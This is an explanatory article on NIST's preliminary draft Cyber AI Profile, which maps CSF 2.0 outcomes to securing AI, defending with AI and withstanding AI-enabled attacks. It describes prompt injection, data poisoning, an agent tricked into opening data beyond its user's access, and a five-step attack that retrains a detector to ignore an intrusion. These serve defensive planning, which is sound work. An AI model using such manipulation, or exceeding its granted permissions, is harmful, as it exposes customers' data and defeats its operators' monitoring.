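# The NIST Cyber AI Profile: what the December 2025 preliminary draft proposes

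## What is the Cyber AI Profile, and how does it use the Cybersecurity Framework?

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is draft guidance on the cybersecurity of AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, a Department of Commerce agency, publishes voluntary technical guidance and standards. One of its most widely used publications is the Cybersecurity Framework, a structured list of security outcomes that organisations can use to plan and check their defences. For each outcome, the profile notes what AI changes, if anything, and proposes how soon an organisation should address that outcome. It does this separately for protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI.

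The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which NIST (2026) describes as a "collaborative hub" for experts from industry, government and academia. The publication page lists nine authors. Two work at NIST, and the other seven wrote their parts for MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government.

### The framework underneath

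NIST (2024) published the current version of the framework, CSF 2.0, in February 2024. Earlier versions had the title "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", which NIST has dropped. CSF 2.0 is for organisations of any size, in any sector. Its centre is the Core, a hierarchy with six Functions at the top:

- Govern (GV): the organisation sets its strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk, and monitors them.
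- Identify (ID): it works out what assets and suppliers it has and what risks they bring.
- Protect (PR): it puts safeguards in place, such as access control, staff training and data security.
- Detect (DE): it finds and analyses possible attacks.
- Respond (RS): it acts on an incident and contains the effects.
- Recover (RC): it restores the assets and operations that the incident damaged.

The Functions are divided into 22 Categories, and these into 106 Subcategories, each of which states one outcome. Each Subcategory has a code that shows its place in this hierarchy. In ID.RA-06, "ID" stands for the Identify Function, "RA" for its Risk Assessment Category, and "06" for the Subcategory, which reads "Risk responses are chosen, prioritized, planned, tracked, and communicated". The numbering has gaps because NIST moved some outcomes when it revised the framework and left their old numbers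 empty, so ID.AM-07 comes directly after ID.AM-05.

Each Subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method open. NIST stresses that the Core is not a checklist of actions and that its parts are not listed in order of importance. A security manager with a limited budget therefore can't use the Core alone to decide which of its 106 outcomes to pursue first.

Profiles fill that gap. An organisation can write its own, recording which outcomes it achieves now and which it is aiming for. A Community Profile is a baseline of outcomes for a group with shared interests, such as an industry, the users of a technology or the targets of one type of threat. Members of the group can build their own targets on it. NIST has already made Community Profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others, and the Cyber AI Profile is the one for AI.

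The profile gives the 106 outcomes in CSF 2.0 an order of priority and notes where AI makes an outcome harder or easier to achieve, or more urgent. It adds no new outcomes. CSF 2.0 already lists AI systems among the technologies its Core applies to, so an organisation that followed the framework faithfully would, in theory, have covered its AI too.

### From concept paper to preliminary draft

NIST first publicly proposed the profile in a concept paper in February 2025. The accompanying notice, *Share Your Thoughts*, asked for comments by 14 March and announced a workshop for 3 April. According to Megas and colleagues, people from the AI and cybersecurity communities strongly suggested that guidance built on the CSF would be useful. In August and September, NIST held a public working session on each of the profile's three tasks while the authors reviewed the literature.

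NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with a second workshop on 14 January. NIST reported that by the release, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's "community of interest", the group through which it gathers outside advice. That is the number of members, and NIST did not report how many of them contributed anything, although Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described them as 6,500 people who had submitted ideas.

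The cover labels the document an "initial preliminary draft". In its roadmap for the project, NIST (2025) placed the preliminary draft before an "initial public draft", which a second public draft might follow before the final version. The preliminary draft is meant to show the direction of the technical content and collect reactions. Megas and colleagues warn that "significant changes are possible", and parts of the document are unfinished. The glossary page is empty, and many cells list references as "pending additional inputs". Links to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's broader guidance on the responsible use of AI, will be added later because NIST is revising that framework. NIST has since changed the title on the project page to *Cyber SI Profile*, in line with the heading "Super intelligence" now on its AI topic page.

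The profile is voluntary, but NIST notes that governments may adopt the CSF through policies and mandates. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) also told clients that the profile could become a de facto benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took reasonable care with AI. This is a law firm's prediction about an unfinished document, but it explains why companies might read the draft closely even though they have no legal duty to do so.

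### Three Focus Areas

The authors call the three tasks Focus Areas and give each a one-word name.

Secure is about protecting AI systems, their data, their supply chains and the other systems they rely on. The examples range from restaurants that use AI to forecast demand to power grids that use it to balance loads. Defend is about using AI in an organisation's own cyber defence, for instance to sift through large numbers of security alerts, and managing the risks of doing so. Thwart is about building resilience against attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing fraudulent emails or fake a colleague's voice.

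The Cyber AI Profile says that each Focus Area enables the other two. Secure supports Defend because AI-based defences find and react to threats against AI systems better when those systems are already well secured. Secure and Thwart support each other because resilience measures depend on sound basic security, and knowing how attackers use AI shows an organisation where its basic security needs strengthening. The link between Defend and Thwart is clearest in the tables. At ID.IM-01, on learning from evaluations, the Profile suggests under Thwart that organisations consider AI-assisted defences to keep pace with AI-enabled attacks, and refers the reader to the Defend column for how to do this.

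An organisation may still take up one Focus Area at a time, or drop one. But Barbara Cuthill, one of the authors, said in NIST's news release that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". This is hard to dispute for Thwart, since a firm that uses no AI can still receive a phishing email written by AI.

### What the authors count as AI, and what they leave out

The Cyber AI Profile does not define AI, on the grounds that the field changes quickly and a fixed definition would shorten the document's useful life. It uses the term in its broadest sense. "AI systems" are any systems that use AI capabilities, whether standalone or part of a larger system. Examples include large language models (the technology behind chatbots), search engines, recommendation systems, anomaly detectors, expert systems that follow rules written by people, and agents that act with some autonomy.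 The AI techniques it lists include regression, fuzzy logic and deep neural networks.

Because the Cyber AI Profile covers so many types of AI, a decades-old expert system and an agent that can run code on a company's servers share the same row and the same rating, even though their risks are very different. The profile addresses this by pointing out in individual cells where one type of AI needs special care. For example, under ID.RA-03, which covers identifying threats, it notes that systems built on language models can sometimes execute arbitrary code, and that an attacker might manipulate them into doing so.

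The Cyber AI Profile is for organisations that build AI, buy it, want to use it in their defences, or worry about attackers who have it. It assumes that all of them already run a cybersecurity programme and proposes AI-specific additions, so a firm starting from nothing would need CSF 2.0 and its supporting guides first. NIST is preparing a companion series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), to cover the specific security controls that an AI system needs.

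The Cyber AI Profile limits its scope to cybersecurity but does not keep to that limit strictly. Under GV.OC-03, on legal requirements, it mentions the unsettled law on the fair use of copyrighted material.

### How to read the tables

Most of the document consists of six long tables, one for each Function, with a row for every Subcategory. The left-hand column repeats the outcome from the CSF. Next to it stands a column of General Considerations, for points about AI that apply to more than one Focus Area. Three further columns belong to Secure, Defend and Thwart, and a cell in these can contain up to four things:

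- a Proposed Priority of 1, 2 or 3;
- Sample Opportunities, in the Defend column only, which are ways in which AI could help to achieve the outcome;
- Sample Focus Area Considerations, which are notes on what AI changes about achieving it;
- Example Informative References, meaning outside standards, control lists, laws or research papers that bear on it.

The General Considerations column has its own references, mostly to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. These come from an existing NIST mapping between the catalogue and CSF 2.0, so the controls they refer to would apply with or without AI.

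The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" recurs throughout the Profile. It means that NIST found nothing specific to AI for that outcome and Focus Area, and that a competent security programme's existing practices are enough.

The Cyber AI Profile uses three priority ratings. A 1 (High) marks the outcomes most critical to a Focus Area, which an organisation should typically address first with the resources it has. A 2 (Moderate) marks those to address next. A 3 (Foundational) marks outcomes that, despite the label's name, may be less urgent, though they are generally important. Megas and colleagues caution that Foundational "does not equate to low priority" and that every Subcategory deserves consideration. The ratings don't measure difficulty. Megas and colleagues call the rating a "subjective exercise" that draws on field observations and expert judgement, and they expect organisations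 to change the ratings to suit their circumstances.

In this scheme, how urgent a task is does not depend on how new it is. ID.RA-07, on managing changes, is rated 1 under Defend, meaning an organisation should address it early, even though standard practices apply. ID.IM-04, on incident response plans, is rated only 3 under Secure, but its entry includes steps that an ordinary plan would lack, such as cutting back a model's access to data and tools, and restoring an earlier version of the model or its training dataset.

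### One row in full: ID.RA-06

Under ID.RA-06, an organisation has to decide whether to fix, reduce, transfer or accept each risk it has identified, and then keep track of the decision. ID.RA-06 has a different rating in each of the three Focus Areas.

| Column | Priority | Content of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| General Considerations | (none) | No general considerations |
| Secure | 3 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply |
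| Defend | 2 | Opportunities: AI can predict how incidents will turn out, give early warning of vulnerabilities, help staff to rank defensive actions and help them to communicate decisions. Consideration: define the conditions for disabling the AI's autonomy during a risk response |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply. Rationale: AI raises the baseline of risk and makes attacks easier to carry out, but the controls stay the same |

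The Cyber AI Profile gives no explicit reason for the 3 under Secure, but the neighbouring rows suggest that AI changes how companies find and assess risks more than how they decide what to do about them. Under Secure, the Profile assigns a 1 to finding vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01), identifying threats (ID.RA-03) and estimating impacts (ID.RA-04), because AI brings new kinds of weakness, such as inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model misbehave. For example, a company may need unfamiliar tests to learn that outsiders can trick its customer-service chatbot into revealing account details. Deciding whether to restrict the chatbot, switch it off or accept the risk, and recording who decided, is then much the same as for any other software.

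Under Defend, AI can make some of the decisions. This is useful, but it creates a problem that the other two columns lack, because a tool that ranks risks and acts on them can act wrongly during an incident. The profile therefore advises deciding in advance when people should take away the tool's autonomy.

The 1 under Thwart reflects a possible increase in attacks, not a new method. If AI lets more people mount attacks, an organisation will have more risks to decide on and less time for each, so a slow or disorderly process will do more harm than before. This rationale is sensible but so general that it could support a 1 for almost any outcome in the framework. The draft gives a more specific argument for the same rating two rows down, at ID.RA-08. Attackers with AI can exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale, so an organisation needs to move faster when someone reports a flaw.

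## What does the draft recommend for securing AI systems?

Megas and colleagues base the Secure Focus Area on the claim that AI systems tend to be more opaque and harder to predict than other software, with vulnerabilities that depend more on context. This makes flaws hard to find, confirm and document. They can also be hard to fix, because some lie in the model itself or in its training data. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually rewrite the faulty lines, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

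Take an invented broadband company that buys access to a language model and builds a customer-service agent on it. The agent chats with customers, looks up their records and issues small refunds. Four terms that the draft uses without defining them describe what could go wrong:

- Data poisoning: an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, so that it later misbehaves. Someone might plant web pages that teach the model to send customers to a fraudulent payment site.
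- Adversarial input: an attacker designs an input to make a finished model fail, such as a photo with changes too small for people to notice that an image classifier then mislabels.
- Prompt injection: an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The text may be a customer's message or a document that the agent opens.
- Concept drift: the world changes until the patterns a model learned no longer hold. This needs no attacker. If the company changes its tariffs, a model trained on old complaints may misjudge new ones.

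Prompt injection is the most obvious threat to this agent, but the considerations under Secure mention it only once, in ID.RA-02 (rated 2), which covers threat intelligence. There the draft notes that new techniques are more likely to appear in AI journals than in other security sources. Elsewhere it uses the term "adversarial input", which may or may not include prompt injection.

### Suppliers and data

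Secure extends ordinary supply-chain security mainly by counting data among the things suppliers provide. Under GV.SC-01 (rated 2), which covers setting up a supply-chain risk programme, an organisation should give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. This applies to both training data and the data a model receives in use, such as a customer's message.

GV.SC-03, on building supply-chain risk into wider risk management, makes nearly the same point about data but is rated 1. The draft oddly treats integrating a supply-chain risk programme as more urgent than having one, and doesn't explain why. GV.SC-07, on monitoring a supplier's risks throughout the relationship, is also rated 1, although the methods stay largely the same. The draft gives a better reason for that rating under GV.SC-04, where it says an AI service may rely on outsiders for its data, computing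 power, software and the model itself.

ID.AM-07 (rated 1) covers data inventories. For AI, the inventory should show where each dataset came from, which consents or use agreements apply to it, and how developers altered it during training. Modified data could indicate poisoning. Under ID.AM-08 (rated 1), organisations should also maintain the quality of data throughout its life, because one system's output, including its errors, may become another's training data.

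An organisation that trains its own models can keep such records, but a buyer often can't. The Cyber AI Profile mentions "the lack of visibility into third-party tools" at ID.RA-09. The Secure column does not separate steps a buyer can take from those only a developer can take, so the broadband company has to work this out row by row.

### Traffic, vulnerabilities and changes

ID.AM-03 (rated 1) is about mapping network traffic. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting it into four classes:

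- internal traffic that people generate;
- internal traffic from ordinary automated jobs;
- internal traffic from AI tools, for example when they search the web;
- external traffic, which is hard to divide into human and bot.

The draft also recommends tracking connections to dataset sources and model registries, where developers download models, because these connections might reveal a supply-chain attack. Under DE.CM-01 (rated 2), security staff should monitor AI traffic separately so that after an incident they can tell whether a person or an AI system started it. This only works if AI systems have their own accounts, because the traffic of an agent that logs in with an employee's password will look like the employee's.

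ID.RA-04 (rated 1), on estimating the impact of threats, lists poisoning, adversarial input, drift, data leakage and "error-amplifying feedback loops", in which a system's mistakes affect its later inputs. ID.RA-03 (rated 1), on identifying threats, adds that AI systems may produce unexpected output when an input is unlike anything in their training. A risk assessment for AI therefore has to cover unintended failures as well as attacks.

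ID.RA-07 (rated 2), on managing changes, departs further from normal practice. Ordinarily, someone assesses the likely effects of a change and a manager approves it. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may bring risks that are "unknowable ahead of time", and that the only way to learn the effects may be to make the change and test the result. An organisation would need somewhere to test changes safely, and a record of every change to the model, its settings and its training data so that it can undo them. The broadband company's agent can also start behaving differently when the vendor updates the model, even if the company has changed nothing.

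### What an agent can reach, run and reveal

Under PR.AA-01 (rated 1), AI systems may need their own identities and credentials, so that the organisation can trace each action to the system that took it. PR.AA-05 (rated 1) covers permissions. AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so they may need separate policies based on least privilege, the principle that an account gets only the access its role requires. The best reason for this, given under PR.AA-02, is that an agent may have access to data or tools that its user lacks. For example, a customer who can't open the billing database might persuade the agent to open it.

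Some agents can also write and run code. Under PR.PS-05 (rated 2), organisations should in most cases restrict this ability, confine it to an isolated sandbox, require approval and monitoring, or forbid it. That priority looks low, because ID.RA-03 (rated 1) lists agents being manipulated into running code as a threat to consider.

PR.DS-10 (rated 1) is about protecting data while a system is using it. Megas and colleagues compare a service that retrieves information using SQL, the standard query language for databases, with one that uses AI to search by meaning. An SQL query for the invoices of customer 4471 returns only those invoices. A semantic search for "problems with my last bill" returns the texts closest in meaning, which may include another customer's complaint. The contrast is fair, but a company can reduce the risk by limiting the search to the current customer's files.

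According to the same row, a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. If the agent can read every client's record, the company should protect the agent as carefully as the whole client database, even though each conversation concerns only one person.

### Settings, logs and monitoring

An AI system's behaviour depends heavily on its settings. PR.PS-01 (rated 1) therefore extends configuration management to hyperparameters, which are values that developers choose rather than ones the model learns. The draft recommends that organisations track these and keep old versions, as they do with software. PR.PS-04 (rated 1) adds items to the logs, such as detection thresholds and the settings in use when the model produced an answer. Without these records, an investigator who replays a conversation may get a different reply and learn little from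 it.

DE.CM-09 (rated 1) covers monitoring the systems themselves. AI can create data, and write and run its own code, so organisations need new ways to track what it does. They may also monitor the model's inputs and outputs to catch adversarial inputs or strange behaviour. For the broadband company, this would mean storing customers' messages, which are more personal data to protect. DE.CM-06, on monitoring outside service providers, has no considerations specific to AI, but it is rated 1 because many organisations now get their AI from such providers.

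### After an incident

After an incident, investigators may need new expertise and tools to diagnose attacks such as adversarial input (RS.AN-03, rated 1). They also need to know which version of the dataset the model was trained on, when it was trained and with what settings (RS.AN-07, rated 1). Organisations should keep tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files so that they can recover quickly from poisoning (PR.DS-11, rated 2).

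Restoring a backup may not be enough to fix a flawed model. Megas and colleagues point out at PR.IR-03 (rated 2) that earlier versions may share the flaw, and that building a new version without it may be difficult. In the Recover table, RC.RP-01 (rated 2) says the simplest recoveries involve restoring data, updating software or changing credentials, harder ones involve returning to an older version of the system, and the hardest require retraining the model from scratch. Under RC.RP-03 (rated 2), an organisation may have to change the model's data before using it again, because the data may have caused the incident.

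The draft gives the other six Recover rows a 3 under Secure and recommends standard practices for them. This is hard to justify for RC.RP-05, which covers checking restored systems before returning to normal operation. Under Defend in the same row, the draft recommends checking restored models and training data for leftover poisoning, and that check would be just as sensible for a customer-service agent.

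The ratings also put these steps in a strange order. Analysing an incident is rated 1, making backups 2, and the response plan (ID.IM-04) 3. The draft assumes that an ordinary plan already exists, but an organisation that followed the ratings strictly would learn to analyse AI incidents before it had planned how to respond to them.

### The customer-service agent

The table shows where the draft's Secure column would change the broadband company's practice, assuming the company already has a competent security programme. The draft leaves the details open, so the middle column gives one way the company could apply each row.

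| Existing practice | Change for the agent | Rows and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Checks vendors before signing | Also asks how the vendor trained and tested the model, and on what data | GV.SC-06 (2) |
| Gives each employee an account | Gives the agent its own account, which opens only the current customer's record and caps refunds | PR.AA-01 (1), PR.AA-05 (1) |
| Restricts access between parts of its network | Blocks the agent from every system except billing and support | PR.IR-01 (2) |
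| Logs activity on its systems | Also logs the agent's inputs, outputs, actions and settings | PR.PS-04 (1), DE.CM-09 (1) |
| Trains staff to spot phishing | Also teaches them about the model's limits, adversarial input and drift | PR.AT-01 (1) |
| Watches for misuse of its systems | Also checks whether staff paste client records into outside AI tools | DE.CM-03 (2) |
| Has a plan for incidents | Adds steps for cutting the agent's access and working with the vendor | ID.IM-04 (3), RS.MA-01 (2) |

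Under GV.OC-05 (rated 1), the company should also identify which services depend on the agent and have a backup plan, which here could be enough human staff to take over the chats. GV.OC-04 (rated 1), which involves telling users how the AI makes decisions, when it makes mistakes and what to do then, is harder to satisfy. The company can warn customers that the agent may misread a bill and give them a number to call, but it can't fully explain how the model reaches its answers because, as the draft acknowledges, AI systems are opaque.

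Much of the company's work stays the same. It still encrypts data in transit (PR.DS-02), patches its software (PR.PS-02), controls who can enter its buildings (PR.AA-06) and notifies people of incidents (RS.CO-02), all rated 3. Other tasks use the same methods but become more urgent. To contain an incident (RS.MI-01, rated 2), the company would disable the agent's account, as it would for an employee whose password had leaked, but it would have less time because an agent can act faster than a person.

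The rows on training data, model backups and retraining describe work that only the vendor can do. The company can turn them into contract terms under GV.SC-05 (rated 2), for example by requiring the vendor to keep earlier versions of the model available. A broadband company may not have enough bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI developer.

### From outcomes to controls: COSAiS

Because the CSF focuses on outcomes, the company still has to make most of the technical decisions itself. PR.AA-05 calls for limiting the agent's permissions, but doesn't specify which permissions a customer-service agent needs or how to enforce the limits. Some of the more specific safeguards also appear where the company might not look. At PR.DS-10, only the Defend column mentions filtering a model's outputs and redacting sensitive data as the system runs.

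The references in the Secure column are of limited help. They often cite a list of the top ten risks for language models published by OWASP, a security non-profit, but they nearly always cite its entry on supply chains, even in rows on access permissions and incident notices.

NIST plans to provide the missing detail in its COSAiS series of control overlays. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure from the SP 800-53 catalogue, such as AC-06, Least Privilege. NIST groups controls into baselines, starting sets for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular situation. It can add or remove controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open and explain how a control applies. The announcement in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* calls overlays "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements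 and guidance.

An annotated outline from NIST (2026) shows what this might look like for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Its two examples are a model that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. Under AC-06, an organisation would set the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model) throughout the model's life. This is still fairly general, but an auditor could ask to see the list of rights. The outline also proposes SI-10, for checking inputs, and SI-15, for filtering outputs. In the Cyber AI Profile, the general references at PR.DS-10 include SI-10 but not SI-15.

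NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for developers could help vendors and buyers divide the work. NIST (2025) suggests linking this overlay to existing guidance on secure software development and on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

Progress has been slow. In its FAQ, NIST aimed to publish the first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the target to between April and June 2026 and planned to complete the series in 2027, "pending available resources". But the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the outline. The October update only changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, to comply with *Inaugurating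 The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House executive order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The broadband company would need the overlays for generative AI and for single agents. NIST plans to release the generative AI overlay after the one for predictive AI, and the agent overlays last. The outline also assumes that organisations have already implemented the moderate baseline, which a private company may not have done, though NIST intends to revisit that assumption. For now, the company can look up the SP 800-53 controls that the Profile lists beside each outcome, such as AC-06 at PR.AA-05, and work out for itself how they apply to a language model.

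## What does it say about defending with AI and withstanding attacks that use AI?

The broadband company needs to protect its customer-service agent, but it might also buy AI to help with defense, such as a tool that reads security alerts overnight and disconnects any laptop that behaves strangely. The Defend Focus Area covers tools like this, while Thwart covers withstanding attacks that use AI.

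Megas and colleagues sort the defensive uses of AI into four groups:

- Mission assurance: checking systems against company policy and outside regulations, explaining technical risks to executives, and planning which systems to restore first after an incident.
- Predictive and proactive: forecasting attacks, profiling likely attackers from public sources, and predicting when equipment will need replacing.
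- Investigation and analysis: spotting unusual behaviour by users or machines, and reading source code for flaws and malicious logic.
- Response and remediation: locking down systems automatically, handling routine help-desk requests, drafting incident reports, and staging realistic exercises for staff.

Some of these defensive uses of AI are old. Defenders have used various types of AI for decades, and generative AI has recently widened what they can do, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress. Other uses are experimental, such as "swarms" of agents that look for attacks together and check one another's work. *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) reports that NIST followed up in August 2026 with a draft guide on using AI for CSF 2.0 analysis, profiles and risk governance.

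### Monitoring, correlation and triage

The main Defend proposals are in the rows on finding and sorting possible attacks. Under DE.CM-01 and DE.CM-09 (both rated 1), AI agents, working alone or in teams, would monitor networks and computers and flag anomalies. Megas and colleagues hope this will help organisations predict attacks as well as react to them. Under DE.CM-09, someone also has to monitor the defensive AI. If it writes unexpected files or generates its own programs, an attacker may be manipulating it.

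DE.AE-03 (rated 1) covers combining information from several sources. Suppose an engineer's account at the broadband company logs in from a new city, a server sends out slightly more data than usual, and a new administrator account appears. Each event could have an innocent explanation, and a different tool may record each one. An analyst who saw all three within ten minutes would worry. AI can make this kind of comparison across far more records than an analyst could read.

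Once alerts become incident reports, AI can help triage them and recommend ways to contain the damage (RS.MA-02, rated 1). It can also flag incidents that involve an attack on an AI system, such as data poisoning, so that staff can rank them properly (RS.MA-03, rated 1).

If AI tools also act on what they find, someone has to be responsible for their actions. The draft profile proposes that organisations assign responsibility for automated steps such as blocking traffic (GV.RR-02, rated 1) and identify the leaders who approve and oversee these steps (GV.RR-01, rated 1). If the broadband company's tool wrongly disconnects the billing server at 3 a.m., a named manager should have approved the rule behind it. The company would also need someone on call who can reverse the action, which neither row mentions.

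The draft offers little evidence that the tools work. Six rows repeat nearly the same sentence about AI flagging anomalies faster than other tools, and none gives a figure. At ID.RA-05 (rated 2), Megas and colleagues sensibly advise organisations to check that a tool is mature enough for its purpose before deploying it, but the only example they cite of such maturity is a Google Cloud blog post introducing Google's own AI features. Buyers have no agreed test to use either, since GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. For now, the broadband company would have to run a trial on its own network.

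### Human review, confidence thresholds and the off switch

Most of the safeguards under Defend involve people checking the AI's work. Policies should require someone to look for false alarms and missed attacks before the organisation makes a risk decision (GV.PO-01, rated 1). Before AI changes the network or uses special privileges, a person or a policy-based check should approve the action (PR.IR-01, rated 2). Analysts also need training to spot hallucinations, bias and manipulated answers before they act on them (PR.AT-01, rated 1).

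GV.OC-05 (rated 2) adds confidence thresholds, which indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. The broadband company might let its tool disconnect a laptop when it rates an attack as at least 95% likely, send cases between 60% and 95% to an analyst, and log the rest. This works only if the percentages are accurate, which the draft does not tell organisations to check. If only half of the alerts marked 95% are real attacks, half of the disconnections they trigger will be mistakes.

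The last safeguard is to take away the tool's autonomy, under conditions that organisations should set in advance (ID.RA-06, rated 2). Containment procedures should include quickly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges (RS.MI-01, rated 3), and organisations need triggers for returning to an earlier version of an AI component (RS.MA-05, rated 2). A rating of 3 seems too low a priority for containment, because a defensive agent may be able to shut down much of the network, and an attacker who controlled it could do great damage.

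These safeguards take time, and speed is the main reason to buy the tools. Megas and colleagues mention the need to balance oversight and automation (GV.OC-02, rated 2) but don't say which actions can go ahead without approval. One sensible test is how easily staff can undo the action. Disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes does little harm if the tool is wrong, whereas wiping a server might destroy records. GAO makes a similar distinction in one of its options for policymakers, which is to require human authorisation for "consequential" actions that AI initiates.

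Under PR.IR-03 (rated 1), the draft proposes switching automatically to a trusted version of the model when the current one fails, but that version may share the same flaw. For critical functions, GAO suggests a more cautious, predictable fallback, such as a rule-based tool or a manual procedure, which would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

### How an attacker can retrain a detector

The draft's most instructive example is at GV.SC-01 (rated 2), the first of the supply-chain rows. It concerns a detector that uses online learning, meaning that it keeps adjusting itself to the network's daily activity. The attack has five steps:

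1. The organisation installs the detector, which raises an alarm when it sees suspicious behaviour and learns from what happens next.
2. The attacker works out a behaviour that triggers the alarm but leaves the network running normally.
3. The attacker repeats it. Each time, staff investigate and find nothing wrong.
4. The detector learns that this behaviour produces false alarms and stops reporting it.
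5. The attacker uses the same behaviour in a real intrusion, and nobody receives an alert.

This is data poisoning, although the attacker never opens a training file. The detector trains on the network's activity, so anyone who can influence that activity can influence what it learns. Human analysts can be fooled the same way, since people also start to ignore an alarm that keeps proving false, but an analyst, unlike the detector, can question why it keeps going off.

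Megas and colleagues suggest either forbidding online training or validating the data. However, a detector that never learns will suffer from concept drift as the network changes. A compromise would be to retrain the detector at intervals on data that staff have checked, and test each new version on a fixed set of known attacks. PR.PS-06 (rated 2) supports the testing, since it recommends blocking deployment if safety or quality drops. The attack in the example would then fail at step 4 if the test set included the behaviour in question.

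GV.SC-01 cites NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for further reading. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy in November, with a focus on attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

### Why one metric is not enough

Under ID.IM-01, which covers learning from evaluations, the General Considerations column warns that an F1 score may hide how well a system is doing. Suppose, for example, the broadband company tries two detectors on the same 10,000 events, of which 100 are real attacks.

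| | Detector A | Detector B | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Attacks caught | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| False alarms | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Precision | 40% | 80% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. For detector A, this is 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm, which for A is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

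F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For A, this gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.53. Detector B has the same two percentages swapped, so its F1 score is identical, even though it misses 60 attacks and A misses 20.

Which one to buy depends on the consequences of mistakes. If an analyst needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, A wastes 60 hours and B wastes 5. Catching 40 more attacks is probably worth the extra 55 hours of work. But if the detector cuts off customers automatically, A's 120 false alarms look much worse.

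Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, is even less useful here. Treating every event as harmless, as if there were no detector, would score 99.0%, higher than detector A, because 99% of the events are harmless. The Secure column of ID.IM-01 states more generally that accuracy often fails to show whether a model performs adequately.

The Defend column lists reducing false positives (false alarms) as a goal in several places, but a tool can do well on that measure while missing attacks. GV.OV-01 (rated 2) therefore recommends checking that fewer false alarms have not led to missed attacks. GV.OV-03 (rated 2) recommends measuring precision, recall and how often staff override the AI.

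### What is different about attacks that use AI

According to Megas and colleagues, AI-enabled attacks differ from other attacks in their speed and scale, how easy they are to launch, and their "dynamic and optimized nature". The draft doesn't explain the last phrase, but RS.MI-01 suggests that it refers to attacks that adapt to avoid detection.

The Thwart section gives three examples of how attackers can use AI. First, AI can help them deceive staff with convincing emails, fake audio and video, and realistic malicious websites, and tailor these to people based on their social media posts. Second, it can help them write new malware that security software doesn't recognise, because many products look for the signatures of known malware. Third, AI agents can run several phases of an attack on their own, from surveying the target to collecting its data.

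The High ratings under Thwart follow from these features, but most of the advice attached to them is familiar:

| Outcome | Rows, all rated 1 | Advice under Thwart |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | PR.AT-01, PR.AT-02 | Teach everyone about AI-enabled phishing and social engineering. Train specialists, such as incident responders, to recognise and confirm AI-enabled attacks |
| Vulnerability disclosure | ID.RA-08 | Standard practices, with higher priority |
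| Maintaining software and hardware | PR.PS-02, PR.PS-03 | Additional scanning and replacement |
| Credentials and permissions | PR.AA-01, PR.AA-05 | Standard practices, because AI makes it easier to obtain credentials |
| Network access | PR.IR-01 | Extra layers of security, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) |

Other cells refer the reader to Defend. Three of these have a priority of 1 under Thwart: network monitoring (DE.CM-01), the use of threat intelligence in analysis (DE.AE-07) and the ranking of incidents (RS.MA-03). Their only guidance for a company that wants to withstand AI-enabled attacks without buying AI defences is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

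Some of the referrals don't fit at all. For RS.AN-08 (rated 2), which is about estimating the size of an incident, the Defend column covers damage to the organisation's own models and leaks of its training data. For RC.RP-03 (rated 3), it recommends testing backups of models and datasets. Neither entry helps a firm that has no AI and has lost its customer records to an attacker who used AI.

### The case for ordinary practice

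There is a good argument for relying on familiar controls, because an attacker with AI still has to get in somewhere. A strong login check stops a stolen password from working whether a person or an AI agent enters it. Familiar controls also suit small organisations, which may struggle to run AI defences safely.

Some documented attacks support this. According to GAO's summary of industry reports, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and multi-factor authentication turned off. AI increased the campaign's reach, but basic precautions would have blocked this method of entry. The draft's advice at PR.IR-01 fits the case well, but PR.AA-03, which covers authenticating users, is rated only 2 and doesn't mention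 multi-factor authentication.

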